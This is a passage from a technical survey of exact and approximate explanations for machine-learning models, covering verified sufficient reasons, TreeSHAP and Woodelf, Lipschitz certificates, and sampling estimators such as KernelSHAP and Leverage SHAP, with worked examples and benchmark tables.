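Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced VeriX+ in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX+ frees pixels in batches. If half the image passes the test, one verifier call frees all of those pixels. If the batch fails, VeriX+ splits it and tests the parts. This can reduce the number of calls to two, but it takes more than one call per pixel when every pixel belongs in the explanation. VeriX+ also tests pixels in a better order, using bounds on how far each pixel can lower the predicted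 class's score. It cut computation time by 90% on MNIST and explanation size by 38% on GTSRB.

### Proving the reason on a smaller network

Abstraction and refinement reduces the time each verifier call takes. Bassan and colleagues first build a coarse version of the network by merging neurons that behave alike across the region in question. For each class, the coarse network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the original network's prediction stays the same throughout the region.

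When the ranges overlap, the algorithm takes a counterexample from the coarse network and runs it on the original. If the original network's prediction changes, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise, merging neurons created the counterexample, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time, up to the full network if necessary.

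A toy network with three inputs and two classes illustrates the method with a simplified merging rule. When the second and third inputs are fixed, the coarse network's output ranges are 31–59 for the predicted class and 12–28 for the other. These don't overlap, so the two inputs are sufficient. When only the third input is fixed, the ranges are 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap. Splitting one neuron off from the merged group narrows them to 37–55 and 8–22, so the third input is sufficient on its own, and the full network isn't needed to prove it.

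The MNIST network in the main experiments had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks each had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by ordinary layers. The table gives the average time to complete an explanation, and the average explanation size when Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods after 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

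| Dataset | Time on the full network | Time with abstraction | Reduction | Pixels at the deadline, full network | Pixels at the deadline, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

The difference in size comes entirely from the deadline, because both methods test features in the same order and would reach the same explanation if they ran to completion. Abstraction helps less when the network is easy to verify. On a medical text classifier with few nonlinear neurons, it reduced the time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

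Even with these large savings, one machine would need almost four years to explain a million images of digits at 122 seconds each. The CIFAR-10 guarantee is also very narrow. It covers changes of at most 0.001 to the free pixels, because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the guarantee covers no other standard 8-bit image.

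### Larger networks

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tried their algorithm, FaVeX, on networks with up to 230,000 ReLU neurons. Consecutive calls to the verifier often differ by a single pixel, so FaVeX can reuse the verifier's earlier case splits. It also looks for a counterexample by starting from the last near miss and changing only the new pixel. On a traffic-sign network with 100 neurons, this reduced the average time to 30 seconds, from 477 seconds with batch search.

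The standard definition of a minimal explanation was of little use on the largest network. With 60 seconds per call, explaining one digit took about four hours, and the explanation still contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it had not shown that any of those pixels was necessary.

De Palma and colleagues therefore put pixels into three groups: those the verifier proved safe to free, those with a counterexample, and those it could not decide. They let the undecided pixels vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This reduced the time to 74 minutes for a digit and 109 minutes for a CIFAR-10 photograph, averaged over only three images each. The average digit had 207 pixels with counterexamples and 249 undecided ones. Together these pixels still form a sufficient reason, but a counterexample that also changes undecided pixels does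 not prove that the pixel under test is necessary. The network had been trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of this size would probably be harder to verify.

*FAME*, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), frees many pixels with a single calculation. It uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate the most that each pixel can take from the predicted class's lead. It adds these amounts up, because two pixels that are harmless separately can change the prediction together. If the guaranteed lead is 10 and three pixels can remove at most 2, 3 and 7, it is safe to free the first two, which remove at most 5, but not all three, which could remove up to 12. FAME then recomputes the bounds to find more pixels to free.

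Repetition was essential on a small CIFAR-10 residual network with five convolutional layers. One round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-center GPU. Boumazouza and colleagues also give a lower average of 241 for the complete method. With either figure, more than half the image remained in the explanation, with no proof that the explanation was minimal. The exact method, VeriX+, ran out of time or memory on this network.

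### Looser reasons and simpler models

Explanations with hundreds of pixels strengthen the complaint that strict sufficiency is too demanding. Probabilistic sufficiency, which only requires the prediction to stay the same with probability at least δ, should allow shorter explanations. But in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues point out that fixing more features can lower this probability, which undermines the greedy algorithm.

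The fraud rule shows the problem. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, a payment passes with probability 9/16, or 56%. Fixing its status as online lowers this to 1/8. Suppose δ is 55% and the greedy algorithm tests the warning signs first. With the other three features fixed, freeing any one sign lowers the probability to 50%, so the algorithm keeps all three fixed. It then frees online status and returns a three-feature explanation, although the empty set already meets the 55% threshold. A minimal probabilistic reason is hard to compute even for a decision tree, where a strict one is easy to find.

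Strict explanations still depend on progress in verification. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) stated that existing verifiers "still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks". Another option is to choose a model that suits the verifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) works with networks that process each feature in its own small subnetwork and add up the results. The number of verifier calls then grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and each call involves a subnetwork with a single input.

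## The case for models whose exact answers are cheap

Some researchers argue that people who need exact explanations or certificates should choose or train a model for which these take little more computation than the prediction itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that opaque models are more accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features.

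### Additive models

An additive model computes one term for each feature and adds up the terms:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Linear models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) make a prediction by adding up terms, and those terms are also the explanation, so it needs no separate computation. In a linear model, each term is a coefficient times the feature's value, as Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) note in *Local MDI+*. An EBM instead learns a curve for each feature, so a term can rise, level off and fall as the feature's value increases.

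Suppose the bank simplifies its loan model to income + 2 × savings − 2 × debt. The refused applicant still scores 10, and the approved applicant in the background set now scores 70. Subtracting the approved applicant's terms from the refused applicant's gives −10 for income, −30 for savings and −20 for debt, which add up to −60. These differences are the exact Shapley values, because switching a feature changes the score by the same amount whichever features have already been switched. The sum over 2^d sets therefore reduces to d subtractions.

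Sufficient reasons are just as easy to find. The applicant is 25 points short of approval. Within the ranges used earlier, the best income would add 20 points, the best savings 50 and the best debt 40. The applicant is still denied as long as the gains from the features left free to vary total less than 25. Only income can therefore be left free, and savings and debt together are the smallest sufficient reason. In an additive model, freeing features from the smallest gain to the largest always finds the smallest reason, without a verifier.

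However, the simplified model is not equivalent to the original. It gives an extra 60 points to an applicant with savings of 30 and no debt, while the original gives none. No sum of a savings term and a debt term can reproduce max(0, debt − savings), because the effect of each feature depends on the other.

### Exact Shapley values for trees

Decision trees can represent such interactions, and popular tools such as XGBoost and CatBoost build models that add up the outputs of many trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for these models without going through every set of features.

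Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for trees because each leaf depends only on the features along its path. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the example of a leaf that adds 4 to the output for anyone with an age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The patient has an age of 35, sugar of 60 and cholesterol of 200, and the only background row has values of 60, 80 and 180. The prediction reaches the leaf only when age has the patient's value and sugar has the background value. When features switch one at a time from background to patient values, age switches before sugar in half of all orders, which adds 4 and then removes it. In the other half, the prediction never reaches the leaf. The leaf therefore contributes +2 to age, −2 to sugar and 0 to cholesterol, however many other features the model has.

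When a split uses an absent feature, the original TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows, which is recorded in the tree. It does this for all sets of features at once by tracking what proportion of them reaches each node. Because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on the size of the set, TreeSHAP keeps a separate proportion for each size. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path in turn to find that feature's contribution. With D features on the path, each removal takes about D steps, so the leaf takes about D².

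For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time is proportional to TLD², compared with TL2^d for the direct sum over all subsets of d features. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, that is about 100 million steps instead of 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

Later work reduced the time further. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) turns each path into a separate job for a graphics processor (GPU). One GPU was up to 19 times as fast as 40 processor cores, and eight GPUs computed explanations for 1.2 million rows per second. Linear TreeSHAP reduces the computation per row to TLD, but Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, warn that it is numerically unstable. A newer method, TreeGrad-SHAP, greatly reduces this problem.

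Explanations against a real background set take longer because the standard SHAP software compares every explained row with every background row. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, avoids this by recording which splits on a path each row would pass. A path with six splits has only 64 possible patterns. Woodelf counts the background rows with each pattern, calculates the contributions for all 64 patterns an explained row could have, and then looks up the contributions for each explained row. Its running time therefore doesn't scale with the product of the number of explained rows, n, and the number of background rows, m.

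Nadel and Wettenstein tested this on 2,984,154 network connections, with 4,898,431 background rows and a model of 100 trees of depth 6. Pairing each connection with each background row gives almost 15 trillion pairs.

| Method | Cost grows with | Time for all explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SHAP software | nmTLD | 8 years (estimated) |
| GPUTreeShap | nmTLD, spread over a GPU | 3 months (estimated) |
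| PLTreeShap | mTL + nT3^D D | 44 minutes |
| Woodelf | mTL + nTLD + TL3^D D | 162 seconds, or 16 on a GPU |

Woodelf averages 54 microseconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, but its 3^D term, where D is tree depth, makes deep trees impractical. Wettenstein and colleagues reduced this term to 2^D × D by exploiting regularities in Woodelf's tables. At depth 12, this cut the time for a large fraud dataset from 58 minutes to under 2 minutes. The new version handled trees up to depth 21 with 50 GB of memory.

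None of this changes what a Shapley value measures, so the objections to Shapley rankings also apply to TreeSHAP. Liang and colleagues propose a different method, based on the fact that a tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression with one column for each split. The tree's contributions can therefore, in principle, be read off like those of a linear model. But their method also adds the raw features and refits the regression to the training labels, so it explains a model that no longer exactly matches the original forest. It picked out more predictive features than TreeSHAP did on their benchmarks.

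### A new linear model for every query

The most accurate models for small tables are now tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new table's labeled rows as part of their input and make predictions without further training. Their attention layers make it hard to tell how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, a method that uses one of these models, TabICLv2, to build a linear model for each query.

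TICL³ first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole training table. For each query, it then finds the 400 training rows whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to the query's, and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those rows. TICL³'s prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs, whereas LIME's linear models only approximate another model's predictions. A feature's contribution is the sum of its coefficients in the two models, multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

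TICL³ took 27 milliseconds to predict and explain a query. To explain the same TICL³ predictions, LIME took 14.6 seconds per query and KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, took 53.7 seconds. At these rates, a million queries would take 7.5 hours with TICL³, 169 days with LIME and 621 days with KernelSHAP. The gap is so large partly because LIME and KernelSHAP run the predictor on many variations of each query, and TICL³ is slow to run. Explaining one query took them as long as about 540 and 1,990 TICL³ predictions, respectively, so they would be much faster with a faster model. Amortised explainers matched the 27 milliseconds, but building them took 41 to 105 seconds per dataset.

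TICL³ was slightly less accurate than TabICLv2 and slightly more accurate than CatBoost on four collections of classification datasets:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

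Eisenberg and colleagues capped the training sets at 1,600 rows, so the ranking could differ on larger tables. The results still support Rudin's view of accuracy on tables, since EBMs were within about two points of CatBoost on all four collections. A fast version of TICL³ took about twice as long to predict as a single copy of TabICLv2, and the standard version took about nine times as long.

The explanations are exact only for the last step. They do not show how a feature influenced the choice of the 400 rows or the coefficients that TICL³ fitted to them, so a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the prediction. TICL³ also did worse than LIME at finding the features that had generated the labels in synthetic data. Its F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms, averaged 0.54 over four tasks, compared with 0.71 for LIME explaining TabICLv2. The lower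 score doesn't make the TICL³ explanations inaccurate, because a model can predict from features that did not generate the labels, but it does show that an exact explanation of a model may not be a good guide to the data.

### Certificates from a single evaluation

A certificate can be almost free if the designers limit how fast the network's output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certified radius for ordinary straight-line distance:

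radius = (top score − second score) / (L√2)

The √2 covers the worst case, where the same change lowers the top score and raises the second. Suppose L is 1 and a network gives three classes scores of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.5. The margin is 0.7, so no change smaller than 0.7/√2, or about 0.49, can alter the prediction. The network has already computed the scores, so the certificate needs one subtraction and one division. The original loan model's radius of 25/3 has the same form, with L equal to 3 and no √2 because there is only one score.

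Making L small is difficult. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if each of ten layers can double a distance, the upper bound on L is 1,024 and the resulting radius is tiny. Most designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1 or below. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the input without stretching it. Some methods penalize departures from orthogonality during training, while others build the constraint into the layer or into the rule that updates the weights.

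Brau and colleagues show that a large margin does not by itself make a network robust. An ordinary image network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on one image, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to reach the decision boundary. A network with L equal to 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. Training still has to produce large margins, because otherwise the certificates are valid but close to zero. A common training loss, max(0, L√2 × ε − margin), penalizes every example whose certified radius is below a target ε.

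These certificates are exact in theory, but software can get L wrong. Some programs estimate a layer's constant with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Researchers exploited flaws in the reference code for the GloRo method. The code certified 98.42% of a set of digit images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than would be possible if that figure were correct.

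### Training with interval bounds

Interval-bound training, which dates from 2018, makes a network easy to certify with the simplest bounds from verification. For each training example, the program finds the lowest score these bounds allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for each rival. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the usual training loss, calculated from these worst-case scores. Most versions start with a perturbation radius of zero and gradually increase it. After training, computing a certificate takes about as much arithmetic as evaluating the network twice.

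The two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers shows the effect. Its output was m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, and interval bounds gave m ≥ −1.75, although the true minimum was 0.25. Training on this bound would reduce the weight on h₂. At a weight of 0.1, the bound becomes 0 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.25 = 0.05, which is enough for a certificate, but the network now computes a different function. The original output stayed at 1.25 for every x above 0 because the two neurons canceled each other's growth, while the new output rises to 3.05 at x = 1. Interval bounds do not account for such cancellations, so training on them penalizes the cancellations and the network loses some of its ability to fit the data.

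### The price in accuracy

Lipschitz-bounded networks also lose accuracy, and they lose much more on images than the interpretable models above lose on tabular data. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. The last column counts only images that the network both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Required radius | Correct and certified |
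|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 0.14 | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

A radius of 0.14 is small. On a CIFAR image, it allows each of the 3,072 numbers to change by about 0.65 of a brightness level, or one number to change by 36 levels. The best uncertified classifiers have scored around 90% on ImageNet for several years, so certification at this radius lowers accuracy by more than 30 points. Training for a radius of 1 lowers it by another 16.

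More training data improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

Critics object that nobody builds frontier models this way. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write that methods with exact guarantees "scale poorly to large models". Frontier language models also rely on attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity can grow without limit. Researchers have designed substitutes with bounded sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

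Hu and colleagues reply that certifiable networks can now be scaled up too. They replaced attention and convolutions with orthogonal matrices and a step that shifts parts of the image sideways, up or down. On a 400-class version of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference. These results show that size is no longer the main obstacle, but they do not close the gap in accuracy or cover language.

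The objection is much weaker for tabular data. A bank that scores loan applications doesn't need a frontier model. It can keep its existing tree models and use Woodelf to compute exact Shapley values without losing accuracy, or it can switch to TICL³, which stayed within 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on all four collections.

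## The case for sampled explanations as features multiply

Woodelf and TICL³ are fast because each relies on the structure of one kind of model. A bank that scores applicants with a neural network, or that can query a supplier's model but not inspect it, needs another method. Sampling methods use only the model's outputs, so they work on any model, but they give an estimate instead of an exact answer. Researchers who favor sampling argue that an estimate is good enough if its error is known and small compared with the differences the reader cares about.

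Many uses of explanations tolerate a fair amount of error. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An engineer would spot this fault even if the estimated weight of "Posting" were off by a quarter.

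### LIME step by step

LIME first represents the input as a list of yes-or-no components. In a text, each component is a word that is present or absent. In an image, each is a patch of similar pixels that LIME can leave alone or gray out. To make a variation, LIME picks at random how many components to keep and then which ones. It runs the model on the variation and records the output, then repeats the whole process until it has done so N times.

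Each variation then gets a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. For text, D is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of components. If a message has ten different words and σ is 0.25, a variation that keeps nine of them has D = 0.05 and a weight of 0.96, and one that keeps five has D = 0.29 and a weight of 0.25. Raising σ to 0.5 increases the weight of the five-word variation to 0.71. The user has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation.

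Finally, LIME fits a linear model with at most K components. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. It then refits the selected components by weighted least squares. The lasso is a shortcut, because finding the best K components exactly can require searching a huge number of combinations.

### KernelSHAP

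KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for random subsets of features, but its weights come from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee presented it as a version of LIME whose weights make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weight of a set S with s of the d features as

weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of size s. The Shapley values φ are the numbers that minimize

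Σ weight(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i) ]²

The inner sum covers the features in S, and the φ must add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty sets. KernelSHAP always evaluates both sets because the formula gives them infinite weight, according to *shapr* (2025), a guide to a Shapley software package. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights divide nonlinear effects among the features quite differently from the weights in this formula.

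In the loan model with three features, all six sets of one or two features have a weight of 1/3. The least-squares solution is −10 for income, −20 for savings and −10 for debt, the same values the full Shapley formula gave. The fit misses the actual change in score by 10 on four of the six sets because the effect of savings depends on debt.

KernelSHAP saves evaluations by solving the same problem with only a sample of the sets, drawn with probability proportional to their weights. As *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) points out, every evaluation helps to estimate all d Shapley values at once. Averaging over random feature orders uses evaluations less efficiently. In *An unexpected unity*, the regression was much more accurate than order sampling on a decision tree with 10 features and on one that used only 3 of 100 features.

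Suppose the sample for the loan model contains only "savings alone" and "debt alone", besides the two compulsory sets. Switching savings alone lowers the score by 10 and switching debt alone leaves it unchanged, so the fit assigns −10 to savings, 0 to debt and the remaining −30 to income. KernelSHAP programs usually avoid such large errors by pairing each sampled set with its complement, the set of all other features. The complement of "savings alone" is "income and debt", which lowers the score by 10 and so leaves −30 for savings. The fit averages −10 and −30 to get the correct value, −20. Pairing "debt alone" in the same way gives −10 for debt and leaves −10 for income. The result is exact after six evaluations instead of eight, because pairing cancels the errors caused by interactions between two features. Interactions among three or more would usually leave some error.

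The computation that sampling saves grows quickly with the number of features, d. The table uses the SHAP software's default budget of 2d + 2,048 sets, with a single background row.

| Features | Possible sets | Default budget | Possible sets per sampled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,068 | fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,088 | 502 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2,248 | 5.6 × 10^26 |

With 10 features, the sampling budget covers every set of features, so the answer is exact. With 100, it covers all 200 sets that contain one feature or all but one, but not all 9,900 that contain two or all but two. Exact computation by enumeration is infeasible at 100 features, but the sampling budget is less than a tenth larger than at 10.

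### What drives the error

A fixed budget does not give a fixed error. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most Shapley estimators, although they look different, share the same main error term:

mean squared error ≈ (1/m) × Σ Var[ (ρᵢ(S) / q(S)) × (v(S) − h(S)) ]

The sum is over features i, m is the number of sampled sets, q(S) is the probability of drawing S, and ρᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the formula for feature i's Shapley value. The function h is a simple approximation of v that the estimator uses, explicitly or implicitly. In KernelSHAP, h is the best additive fit, and in the most basic weighted averages it is zero.

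The factor 1/m is the usual sampling variance. Quadrupling the number of evaluations halves the typical error, so each additional digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many evaluations. The number required is acceptable for an error of a few percent but very large for an error near zero.

The sum has one term per feature. Under the growth rate that Liu and colleagues treat as natural, the sum is proportional to the number of features, d, so an explanation with twice as many features needs about twice as many evaluations for the same total error. It also needs at least d − 1 sampled sets, because it has d unknown values that must add up to a known total.

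Interactions between features appear in v(S) − h(S), the part of the model's behavior that the approximation misses. If the features do not interact, an additive h matches v exactly, and KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values once it has sampled enough sets to solve for them. A model with 100 features and few interactions can therefore be easier to explain than one with 20 features and many interactions.

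Subtracting a good approximation h can greatly reduce an estimator's variance. Suppose a house-price model gives values around $500,000 whichever features are present, and an additive fit is off by about $5,000. An estimator with h = 0 averages terms on the scale of $500,000. Subtracting the fit first makes the terms about 100 times smaller and the variance about 10,000 times smaller. An estimator can also shrink its terms by sampling differences between neighboring sets, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), but each difference then helps estimate the attribution of only one feature.

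### Lower error at the same budget

Improved estimators change how they sample feature sets, which approximation they use, or both. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) change the sampling. They note that KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic, and replace them with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can affect the fit. The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, picks a set size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then a random set of that size. With 100 features, about 2% of its draws are sets with one feature or all but one, compared with about 20% under KernelSHAP's probabilities.

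Their theorem concerns the total squared error of the regression. No additive explanation can bring this below the level that the true Shapley values reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, Leverage SHAP's estimates come within a factor of 1 + ε of that minimum, using a number of evaluations proportional to

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

This guarantee is probabilistic and applies to one input. As d rises from 20 to 100, d log d grows about eightfold, while 2^d grows by a factor of about 10^24. When ε is 0.1, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% (reducing δ from 5% to 0.1%) increases the second term from 200d to 10,000d. The theorem also bounds the error in the Shapley values themselves, but that bound depends on how strongly the features interact, which the user does not know in advance. Musco and Witter report that later work by Chen and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP.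 In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP software's optimized KernelSHAP.

Regression-adjusted estimators improve the approximation of Shapley values from samples. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, first train a simple model h to predict v(S) from the sampled sets. They compute h's Shapley values exactly, use sampling to estimate those of the remainder, v − h, and add the two to estimate the Shapley values of v. Because exact Shapley values for trees take little computation, h can be a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions. This version, Tree MSR, lets users who cannot replace the original model still benefit from the tree algorithms by applying them to h.

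If the same sets both train h and correct it, the correction is biased, because h fits the sets it was trained on better than it fits others. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, train h on nine and correct it on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. The average of the ten results is unbiased. The table shows the average error of five estimators on eight datasets, with a budget of 40 evaluations per feature. Permutation SHAP averages contributions over random feature orders, and Linear MSR is the regression-adjusted method with a linear h. The last column is the square root of the middle one, which is roughly the error as a share of the Shapley values' overall size.

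| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Approximate relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Linear MSR | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

By the 1/m rule, KernelSHAP would need about 260 evaluations per feature to match the error Tree MSR reaches with 40. Tree MSR had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets. Part of its lead may come from the choice of models. Witter and colleagues explained random forests on the datasets with 30 or more features, and trees are well suited to imitating random forests. But they explained neural networks on the datasets with fewer features, and on one of these, the census dataset Adult, Tree MSR's squared error was still 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Tree MSR needs enough samples to train its trees, and it does worse than KernelSHAP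 when there are very few.

Liu and colleagues used their error formula to choose both the sampling probabilities and the approximation. Their method, EASE, uses a fifth of its evaluations for a pilot sample. It fits an approximation to this sample, finds which set sizes leave the largest weighted errors, and draws more sets of those sizes with the rest. They compared it with other estimators on six benchmarks, at equal budgets of up to 200 evaluations per feature. Two of the benchmarks measured the value of training data instead of explaining predictions. A simple version of EASE had the lowest error over most of the range.

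EASE had a clear lead when explaining a vision transformer's classifications of CIFAR-10 photographs, each divided into 16 patches. The largest budget in that test was 3,200 evaluations, while the exact reference values took 65,536 per image. The lead was small on three tabular datasets, probably because an additive approximation already captured most of the model's behavior. EASE's extra calculations added little to the running time, which was mostly spent on model evaluations.

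### Exact against approximate fitting

Even after sampling, a short explanation requires choosing which features to include. There are 792 ways to choose 5 features from 12, and about 10^14 ways to choose 5 from 1,652. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested whether finding the best choice exactly is worthwhile.

They converted 16 tabular datasets to yes-or-no features, between 12 and 1,652 per dataset, and explained the outputs of small neural networks for ten inputs from each. For each input, they drew 5,000 variations, changing each feature with a probability of about 27%, and gave the same variations to both of their methods. Each explanation was a linear model with at most five nonzero weights that had to match the network's output exactly at the original input.

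The exact method formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable to turn each feature on or off, and runs Gurobi on it for up to 120 seconds. The approximate method, iterative hard thresholding, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, sets all but five to zero, and shifts those five so that the explanation still matches the network at the input. It repeats these steps 5,000 times.

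Gurobi proved its answer optimal for all 100 inputs from the ten datasets with up to 69 features. On the other six datasets, which had 149 features or more, it did so for only 2 of 60 inputs, both from the dataset with 149. For the other 58, it returned the best explanation it had found when time ran out. Iterative hard thresholding took between 0.055 and 0.141 seconds on every dataset, but it ran on a GPU and Gurobi ran on a 24-core processor, so the times are not strictly comparable.

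The two methods produced almost equally good explanations. Their average errors on the sampled variations agreed to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets. On the other four, the approximate method was at most 6% worse, and on three of those Gurobi had run out of time. Where Gurobi could prove its explanation optimal, that explanation was therefore barely better than the approximate one. On the larger datasets, there could be a much better explanation that neither method found. For Musk, which has 644 features, both methods reached an error of 0.124, and Koriche and colleagues could show only that the lowest possible error is at least 0.077.

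The explanation that best fits 5,000 samples is also not necessarily the most useful. Koriche and colleagues measured relevance error, which for a classifier is the share of inputs that receive a different prediction from the original even though the explanation treats them the same. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, Gurobi's proven optimal explanations had a relevance error of 0.070, compared with 0.057 for the approximate ones. The difference is well within the variation between inputs, but it shows that an explanation can be optimal on the samples without having the lowest relevance error.

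Koriche and colleagues also proved how many samples are enough. For five nonzero weights, 100 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for the exact method is about 2.9 million samples. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so increasing the features to 1,652 raises it by about half. In practice, the relevance error stopped improving at 1,000 samples on two of the datasets they examined and at 5,000 on two others, so the bound is useful for judging growth but far too cautious for choosing a sample size.

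LIME did worse than both methods, and more samples did not help. Its explanations used five features and never exactly reproduced the network's output at the input being explained. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was more than 1 on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1, which is enough to put a prediction in the wrong class. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both of their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. More sampling reduces random noise but can't correct an explanation that lacks a needed constraint.

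### Instability between runs

Critics of sampling object that two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In the loan example, the unpaired sample of "savings alone" and "debt alone" attributed 30 of the 40 lost points to income. A sample of "income alone" and "savings alone" would attribute 10 to income, 10 to savings and 20 to debt. The applicant's main problem would be income according to the first run and debt according to the second, although the exact values put savings first.

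Real programs draw many more sets, but the order of two features with similar effects can still change from run to run. Suppose their true values are 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single run will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 22 times as many evaluations. The objection is serious if a bank has to tell applicants the main reason for a refusal, and less so if an engineer is looking for a large fault.

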